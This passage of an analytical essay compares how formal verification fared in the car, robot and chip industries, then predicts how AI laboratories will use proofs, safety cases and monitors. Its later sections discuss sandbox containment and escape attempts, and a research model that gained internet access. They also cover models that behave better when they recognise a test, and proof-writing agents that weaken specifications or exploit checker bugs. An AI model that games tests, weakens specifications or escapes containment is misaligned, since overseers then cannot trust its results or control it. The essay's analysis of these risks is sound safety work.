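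For comparison, *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013), an older study from US aerospace, reports interviews with 31 people at nine organisations, including NASA and Boeing. The interviewers asked whether use of formal methods had changed over five years, what prevented wider use and what might help. Nine of the interviewees were novices, but the organisers chose people and organisations with a known interest in formal methods. Eleven of the 31 worked at Rockwell Collins, Davis's employer.

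None of the four studies focuses on cars or robots. Kaleeswaran and colleagues surveyed engineers at Bosch, but deliberately asked about finding inconsistent specifications rather than about general obstacles to formal methods.

There seems to be no comparable survey of robot makers. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020) surveyed 82 robotics developers, all of whom had used a simulator, though a survey about simulation would tend to attract such people. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) comes closer to formal verification, because run-time monitors can check a robot against a formal specification. It received 55 responses, 33 from developers and 22 from quality-assurance staff, after 1,032 emails and posts on a ROS forum.

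### Scarce expertise and unfinished tools

In all four studies, a lack of expertise ranked at or near the top of the obstacles to adoption. In the expert survey, 71.5% said engineers lack proper training, more than chose any of the other 16 factors. Education was also the largest category in the aerospace study, with 27 of 120 answers. Of the 29 people in Brugger and colleagues' analysis, 19 said verification requires a lot of expertise, and nine said it takes a different way of thinking from ordinary programming.

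Experts may favour this explanation because it blames other people. Only 7.7% agreed that formal methods focus on the wrong problems, and only 13.1% agreed that other approaches to software quality work better. Engineers whose firms had tried a formal method and dropped it might answer differently.

Training may also partly substitute for better tools. Davis notes that five people in the aerospace study complained about tools that weren't user-friendly, and three of them named no other obstacle.

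Two-thirds of the experts in Garavel and colleagues' survey said that academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance. They disagreed about who should fix this, with 38.5% wanting academia to develop usable tools and 36.2% saying researchers should stop at prototypes and leave professional tools to industry. Many commented that researchers earn credit for new results and publications but get little credit or funding for maintaining software. This is a problem for Scania's proposal, which relies on researchers to take the first step.

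Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents rated scalability, or how well a method copes with large systems, as the toughest of seven obstacles. People who had used formal methods in practice rated it as tough more often than people who hadn't, so the concern is not just a prejudice among outsiders.

Chiari and colleagues asked the seven Dezyne users they interviewed some of the questions from the expert survey. Five thought it possible to assess the quality of a complex system without formal methods, compared with 42% of the experts. Seven people are too few for a reliable comparison, but their answers suggest that engineers can use a method every day without considering it indispensable.

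### When an automatic proof fails

Ten of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed wanted more automation or called the lack of it a problem. Automation reduces the work a proof takes, but it can make a failed proof harder to understand.

When a tool reports only that a proof failed, the engineer doesn't know what to investigate. If it can't prove that the steering-fluid lamp comes on when it should, for example, the code may be wrong, a helper function's contract may be too weak, or the solver may have run out of time on a true statement. Nine people described automatic tools as black boxes, and ten said counterexamples from the tool would help.

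Users of automatic tools also have to guide the solver. If it has too many facts, it may fail to prove something simple, so the user has to hide irrelevant ones or split the proof into smaller steps. This manual work requires some knowledge of how the solver searches.

Sixteen of the 29 worried about speed. One called it "unbearable" to wait more than 30 seconds for meaningful feedback. Another said that people who try an immature tool and run into a barrier go back to the way of working they know. Trials probably often end this way, without anyone formally deciding to abandon the technique.

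### Keeping proofs up to date

The studies seem to conflict on how hard it is to maintain proofs when code changes. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents rated maintaining proofs and specifications the least difficult of the seven obstacles. Brugger and colleagues, however, count proof maintenance among their five main barriers, and 12 of the 29 people in their study mentioned it.

Much of the difference probably comes from the techniques involved. Gleirscher and Marmsoler asked about formal methods in general. Among their respondents with practical experience, users of theorem proving were more likely than users of model checking to rate maintenance as tough. A model checker can often recheck a changed design with little help, whereas someone may have to rewrite the contracts and loop invariants that a deductive proof depends on.

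Some proofs also break for no obvious reason. Eight people complained about this instability, in which a small change to one definition makes the solver fail on other proofs. If this happens in an overnight run, the team has to work out the next morning whether the new code is wrong or the solver needs more hints.

Brugger and colleagues advise engineers to start verifying early, when they can still structure the code to make proofs easier. They also advise choosing code that rarely changes, which conflicts with starting early because new code usually changes the most. Boot ROM code, such as NVIDIA's, meets both conditions better than most code.

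Scania's list does not include proof maintenance, even though the company updates its software often. This is probably because the trials ended before anyone had to keep a proof up to date through several releases. Trials can therefore understate the work a technique requires in routine use.

### Comparing the stated reasons

None of these studies was designed to find firms that had abandoned formal verification, so they mostly report reasons for not starting or not expanding it. The nearest thing to evidence about abandonment comes from Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents who intended to use formal methods less or not at all. For them, weak tools and the difficulty of carrying results over from a model to the real system seemed to be bigger problems than a lack of skills.

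The table compares six common reasons. A dash means that the study's published results don't list the reason:

| Reason | Nyberg and colleagues | Gleirscher and Marmsoler | Garavel and colleagues | Brugger and colleagues | Davis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of specification | poor requirements in all four kinds of trial | – | – | 11 of 29 say verification needs clear requirements | 4 answers on uncertain requirements |
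| Scarce expertise | firm would have to recruit | second toughest | 71.5% | 19 of 29 | 27 of 120 answers |
| Slow tools or poor scaling | yes | toughest | 17.7% say methods are too slow for deadlines | 16 of 29 | 10 of 120 answers |
| Legacy code | yes | – | – | 5 of 29 report rewriting code for a proof | – |
| Changing code | – | least difficult | – | 12 of 29 | – |
| No obligation or credit | standards don't require it | regulators are a weak motive | 46.9% say methods don't fit certification | – | 11 of 120 answers on certification |

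The numbers in different columns aren't comparable, because some respondents chose from a list and others answered in their own words. This matters most for the first row, the effort of writing specifications. Neither of the two large surveys offered it as an answer, so the dashes don't show that it is unimportant. The people closest to actual projects mention it often, and at Ford writing specifications took up most of the project.

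Cost is also easy to underestimate, because training, slow tools and vague requirements all cost money too. Only 26.9% of the experts said formal methods are too costly without an immediate benefit, and cost was the smallest category in the aerospace study, with six answers. But in the interviews, where people could explain their reasoning, ten of the 29 brought up costs and benefits when they discussed barriers to adoption, and 22 named how critical the software is as a key criterion for deciding when verification is useful.

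The last row includes two different problems. The first is that nobody requires firms to use formal methods. Four people in the aerospace study raised the second, which is that firms get no credit towards certification for using them. A firm then pays for a proof on top of its usual testing, instead of using the proof to replace some of the tests. ISO 26262 can create a similar problem for carmakers through its rules on trusting tools.

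Four people in the aerospace study suggested that customers should require formal methods in new contracts. This would give managers like Scania's a reason to invest, but it wouldn't supply the missing experts or clarify the requirements. A firm might also meet the obligation with the smallest proof its customer would accept.

### Where intention and use diverge

Gleirscher and Marmsoler found much more interest in starting to use formal methods than in stopping. Of their 216 respondents, 36 had never used formal methods in any application domain, and 26 of those intended to. Of the 180 who had, only nine didn't intend to use them again. Intended use was higher than past use in every named industry.

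This could reflect unmet demand. Gleirscher and Marmsoler suggest that some engineers wanted to use formal methods but had no opportunity or permission. But expressing interest in a questionnaire is easy, and most engineers can't commit their employer's money. Only a minority of the Bosch engineers were positive about using one particular method in their own projects.

People with more experience of a technique were more likely to intend to use it again. They may have learned how useful it is, or those who disliked it may have given up before gaining much experience. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

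The experts were similarly optimistic about the future. About 90% thought formal methods would definitely or probably spread more widely in industry, but only 27% considered them ready for extensive use there. Most expected a financial return, though only 15% expected it immediately. A manager with a one-year budget could agree with them and still reasonably decide not to adopt formal methods.

In the aerospace study, 18 of the 31 participants said their organisation's use of formal methods had grown over the previous five years. However, the study counted static code analysis as a formal method, so some of the growth may have come from ordinary bug-finding tools that don't prove any property of the code. Of the eight who reported no change, three said there was little or no use to begin with.

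Gleirscher and Marmsoler also compared their results with a British survey published in 1993 and found that the two surveys' conclusions were nearly identical. Tools had improved, but many of the old obstacles remained, including difficult notation and resistance to new processes. Because so little changed in nearly 30 years, engineers' stated intentions are weak evidence of future use. A better test would be to ask the same engineers again after five years and check which proofs their firms still run.

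## What the record predicts for AI laboratories

Engineers' intentions have poorly predicted what their firms do, so a forecast for AI laboratories should start from the practices that car, robot and chip makers kept using. "Laboratories" here means the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of their published work on formal verification and safety cases dates from 2026, which is too recent to show whether these practices will last.

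### Five conditions for a practice to last

For each condition, the table lists one practice that lasted and one that stalled. The last column gives a practice that lasted without meeting the condition.

| Condition | Lasted | Stalled | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property needs no product-specific specification | Bosch looks for run-time errors, which are wrong in any program | Scania's contracts depended on vague requirements | CERN formalises requirements for each safety function |
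| Engineers can run the tool without an expert | Bosch's developers type one command | Scania's engineers needed extra supervision to build Uppaal models | NVIDIA had to train its developers first |
| The proof survives frequent change | Dezyne's users generate code from the text they check | Scania would have had to update its Uppaal model by hand | Experts long had to adapt seL4's proofs to each new board |
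| The component is small, stable and reused | NVIDIA verified parts of a boot ROM | PSA needed more than 128 GB of memory to analyse a complete control unit | Bosch analysed a system with two million lines |
| A regulator, standard or customer asks for it | NVIDIA's customers examined its security closely | No standard required proofs at Scania | Chip makers adopted equivalence checking because faults are expensive |

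Every condition has an exception, so none is strictly necessary, and none is enough by itself. For example, Scania's steering-fluid module is small, but the proof about it is still a trial. PSA's trial of Astrée needed no specification, but there is no clear public evidence that PSA continued using it.

The last condition looks weakest because abstract interpretation seems to have spread further among car firms than formal verification, even though ISO 26262 gives both the same grade at ASIL C and D.

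These conditions also come from hindsight. They explain only about half a dozen lasting practices, and five conditions with a list of exceptions could fit almost any record of that size. AI laboratories are a fairer test because their record was not used to choose the conditions.

### Which parts of a laboratory's work fit

A laboratory's main product is a neural network, but a lot of ordinary software surrounds it. During training and testing, a model may run in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the model can reach. Suppose one component of the sandbox handles every request for a network connection:

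```
if address is on the approved list:  allow the connection
otherwise:                           block it and stop the job
```

Engineers can prove that this gate never allows a connection to an address that isn't on the list, because the property is precise and the code is short. The proof also holds for later models, since it doesn't depend on how the model chooses its requests. A robot cell's safety controller has the same advantage.

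It has the same weakness, because the proof doesn't help if some traffic can go around the gate. The gate also can't detect whether a message to an approved address is harmful.

Time limits can also be suitable for formal proof. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Here is one way to guarantee such a limit, using an invented design and numbers. A machine may run only while it holds a valid permit. Each permit expires after 30 seconds, and a machine without a valid permit stops within 5 seconds. After a halt order, the central system issues no more permits, so the last one expires within 30 seconds and every machine stops within 35. This works even if the network fails, because a machine that can't renew its permit stops. The proof assumes that the machines' clocks run at the right speed.

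Other monitors are harder to verify. A laboratory can use one language model to check another's output for signs of misbehaviour, but nobody can define those signs precisely. Engineers could prove that the job stops whenever the monitor raises an alarm, but they would need tests to measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour, just as they need road tests for a car's glare sensor.

A proof about the model's own behaviour meets almost none of the conditions. A rule such as "Never help anyone build a weapon" has no mathematical definition, and further training changes the network, so engineers would have to redo the proof. Size is another obstacle. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and each proof about it covered only small changes to a single image. Some openly published language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000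 times as many.

The record therefore favours proofs about the surrounding software, simple run-time monitors, and safety cases that combine proofs with other evidence.

### What laboratories have proved so far

The published proofs fit this pattern. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification start-up, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

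The team started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The team turned each test into a statement that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq accepted or rejected them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work covered 239 tests and took a few weeks. Claude also patched bugs it found.

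Nobody had to work out what each library is for, which probably explains much of the speed. Astrée has the same advantage at Bosch. But leaving out a library's purpose also limits the guarantee. A compression library that returned the wrong file every time would still meet the specification, unless the original test asserted that the returned file matches the original.

The proofs also assume a simplified computer. They cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. Most servers use other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program on the x86 processors common in servers, and notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.

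*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's proofs of a harder kind of property in the code that the Signal messaging app uses for encryption. One such property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. Proving this requires a product-specific specification, so people guided the AI agent that wrote it. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and Lean accepted only proofs of the approved specification.

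The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, although the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives the figure as over three million. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how an Arm processor works. That is more than twice the length of the seL4 kernel. The processor description is reusable, but a mistake in it could undermine every proof that uses it. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

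Both projects are trials by the definitions used here. Other organisations maintain this software, and a new release can invalidate the proofs. Both laboratories also sell AI models and benefit from showing what those models can do, so they had a reason to choose impressive targets, even ones they didn't need for their own safety.

A more natural target at a laboratory would be the code that trains and runs its models. Engineers keep rewriting this code to make it faster, and the old version can serve as the specification for the new one, as in equivalence checking for chips. According to Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, the start-up Harmonic proved that a faster version of a routine for very large numbers matches the original, and SF-Tensor is formalising a low-level language for NVIDIA's graphics processors so that it can verify programs written in that language.

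Exact equivalence is often too strict for AI code, though. Computers round fractions, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. Engineers would have to specify how large a difference they accept.

Amazon shows that a technology company can make automatic proof part of everyday work. Clark Barrett, who co-created the solver cvc5, says in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that Amazon's production systems call cvc5 billions of times a day. Barrett also runs a verification start-up, so he isn't neutral, but that is far more calls than any trial would need.

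### The work moves to the specification

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make formal verification mainstream, because a proof checker rejects false proofs and the AI can try again. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks this has happened, but warns that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean very different things by "verified". Keles also puts the Anthropic project at a billion lines of Rocq. That is about four million lines per test, which no person will read, so anyone who relies on these proofs has to trust the checker and the statement it checked.

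*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives examples of how the statement can go wrong. In one, a language model had to write the false claim "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" in Lean. The right answer is 45, so no proof should exist. But the model declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The vacuous requirements at Bosch had the same kind of fault.

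Formal models of existing software can also be wrong. When researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it produced roughly the textbook method. The result passed every check but reflected little of how Etcd itself works. In the researchers' benchmark, models written by leading language models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

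Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in showing that customers still need experts. But the benchmark results come from other researchers, and Ford's experience supports the same conclusion, since most of that project went into requirements before any AI was involved.

AI therefore eases some of the five conditions much more than others. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that writing the hints a prover needs requires logic most developers have never learned, and proposes that language models write them. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that Claude could do many difficult proof steps but still needed a "project manager". Models have improved a great deal since, so they probably need less expert guidance now. If they stop needing it, engineers could run a prover without an expert,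 but somebody would still have to judge whether the specification is right.

The size limit for verified programs is also rising. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying small, widely used programs, with a definite plan for adoption. It counts any program under 200,000 lines as small, and that threshold is at least 16 times the size of seL4.

### Safety cases and outside assessors

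Laboratories have also begun to borrow the safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

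OpenAI's November account covers three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. Training runs have no live internet access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

A simplified safety case for one of these measures might look like this:

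| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The gate blocks every address that isn't on the list | formal proof |
| All traffic passes through the gate | inspection of the network, plus a proof about the kernel |
| The model can't break out in some other way | attempts by strong models and human experts |
| The model wouldn't try to cause harm if it did | tests of its behaviour |

A proof can settle the first row and part of the second. OpenAI already has its strongest models continually test the containment, which is relevant to the third row, but a failed attempt to break out doesn't prove that escape is impossible.

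The last row depends on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. "Misalignment" means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The assessment draws on behavioural tests and a separate risk report, so it is closer to Waymo's release criteria than to a proof.

Outsiders have started to examine this evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on site: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

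An assessor in the car industry compares a firm's evidence with the tables in ISO 26262. The assessors at OpenAI have no equivalent, so the value of a proof depends largely on what they choose to ask. A proof is useful if they press the company to show that its sandbox has no gaps, but they will mostly want more tests if they concentrate on the model's behaviour.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. TensorFeed reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

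The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter has to assess severe risks, justify accepting those that remain and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. The justification is similar to a safety case.

Neither requires a formal proof. A developer could offer one as evidence, as a carmaker can under ISO 26262, or rely entirely on tests and written procedures.

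OpenAI responded with its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shows how its practices meet both sets of rules. The framework also draws on ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor can check a management system without examining any proof, as TÜV SÜD did at Mobileye. Laboratories may also develop the "tick box" attitude that Ward still sees among carmakers, because companies reliably produce a document when a rule requires one.

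The rules may become stricter. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety requirements and has announced support for California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Auditor standards could affect the use of formal proof more than a general duty to be safe would, because they would influence what counts as good evidence. Judging by ISO 26262, those standards would probably list formal verification as one option among several.

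### The case for proving how AI behaves

Some researchers want laboratories to aim much higher. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose an approach with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
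- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is accurate, or a limit on the probability that it fails.

The automated car that checks its braking plans is a small example. Its world model is an assumption about how fast pedestrians can walk, its specification forbids the car from entering any place they could reach, and its verifier is the program that calculates those places.

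The argument for this approach starts with the limits of testing. A capable model might recognise a test and behave better than usual, or might later meet a situation no tester imagined. If a single failure could be catastrophic, developers can't wait for one before correcting the design. Engineers in other dangerous industries quantify risks before they go ahead, and Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to do the same.

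A verifier can check each plan or program that the AI produces without a proof about the neural network itself, and a simpler backup system can take over when a check fails. AI is also expected to help write the models, specifications and proofs.

The world model is the hardest part to supply. Even the following-distance formula, which needs only six numbers, depends on how hard a car can brake, and engineers still can't say exactly what that is. A chatbot affects the world mainly through what its users do with the answers. If someone asks how a pesticide works, the world model would have to cover both a farmer who wants to spray an orchard and someone who wants to poison a well. Almost no answer is provably safe if the model includes the poisoner, but without the poisoner the proof doesn't cover the case that matters. Engineers who model workers in a robot cell face a similar choice, but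 a worker in a cell can do far fewer things than a chatbot user.

Commercial pressure is another obstacle. Few people would buy a car that always kept the following distance needed on ice. A chatbot that answered only when it could prove the answer harmless might also lose its users to a less careful competitor.

Supporters can reply that developers should begin where good world models exist, for instance with an AI that controls a power grid. The physics of power grids is well understood, and a proof could prevent real harm. The disagreement is then about whether society can confine powerful AI to such areas. If general-purpose models remain widely available, proofs about power grids will not remove most of the danger.

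Progress since 2024 has been uneven across the three parts. AI has become much better at writing proofs, which helps the verifier, but it is still unreliable at describing real systems and stating what people want. The approach has advanced furthest where the AI's output is a program. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code, and the Scania researchers treated code from language models as untrusted until a tool had verified it. Verification works the same way for accidental and deliberate faults, as long as the specification rules them out.

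This protection is weaker when the same AI also writes the specification. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI agent trained to complete proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving. The agent might also exploit a fault in the checker, such as the Lean bug that Trail of Bits demonstrated. A human prover would probably report such a bug, but training could reward a model for using it.

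### How laboratories differ from carmakers

The lower cost of proofs at AI laboratories is the difference most likely to make the car industry's experience misleading. At Scania's pace, no carmaker could realistically prove a whole control unit's software correct, but a laboratory can have thousands of AI agents work on proofs in parallel. Old code and frequent code changes could then be much smaller obstacles, because an agent can write a new proof overnight. Computing time still costs money, but probably far less than the engineers' time it replaces.

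Laboratories also release new products faster than carmakers, which affects some proofs more than others. Companies like Scania already change their code often, but training a new AI model can alter all of its parameters at once. Laboratories can keep the same sandbox from one model to the next, which gives them another reason to verify it.

A carmaker usually needs approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a regulator to approve a model before release, so AI laboratories lack one possible reason to produce proofs. They also avoid an obstacle. Under ISO 26262, replacing tests with proofs is expensive because the firm then has to show that it can trust the prover. A laboratory can decide for itself how much a proof is worth and whether to produce one.

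The car industry spent years agreeing on what its safety evidence should contain. AI laboratories have no agreed specification for a safe model, and their current proposals leave much undecided. OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards work before they cross certain capability thresholds, starting with a check of how well people can monitor a model. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal doesn't yet define those thresholds or how a laboratory would pass the check.

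Laboratories resemble chip makers more than carmakers in how much a single fault can hurt their business. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, which shows that a containment fault can stop a laboratory's most valuable work for days. Intel became a prominent user of formal verification after its Pentium fault, and a few more pauses like OpenAI's could lead laboratories to adopt it too.

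### Predictions for the end of 2028

The percentages below are judgements, not calculations. Each prediction concerns what companies publish, because nobody outside can check the rest.

1. At least two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will have shown that they rerun formal proofs about their own sandbox, network or security software whenever it changes (65%). If none has, cheap proofs and a suitable target were not enough, and demand from outside matters more than the car industry's record suggests.
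2. Fewer than half of the 123 libraries in Anthropic's project will have a published proof that applies to their latest release (75%). A higher share would mean that AI has largely solved the problem of keeping proofs up to date.
3. No laboratory will have proved that a general-purpose model meets a broad requirement, such as never helping to build a weapon, in every possible conversation (95%). A proof that independent experts accept as covering the real requirement would refute the main argument here, because it would mean that somebody had found a usable specification.
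4. At least two of the three companies will publish a safety case with each major new model, and none of these cases will rely on a formal proof for its claims about the model's goals (55%). The first half is much less certain than the second.
5. Neither California nor the EU will require formal proofs from AI developers (95%). A rule that covers only the software around a model would be enough to make this false.
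6. If one of the three companies discloses a serious fault in software it had formally verified, the cause will be a wrong specification, a wrong assumption or unverified code, and not a false proof that the checker accepted (85%). This is the prediction most at risk from stronger AI, since a model that searches hard enough for an acceptable proof may find a bug in the checker first.
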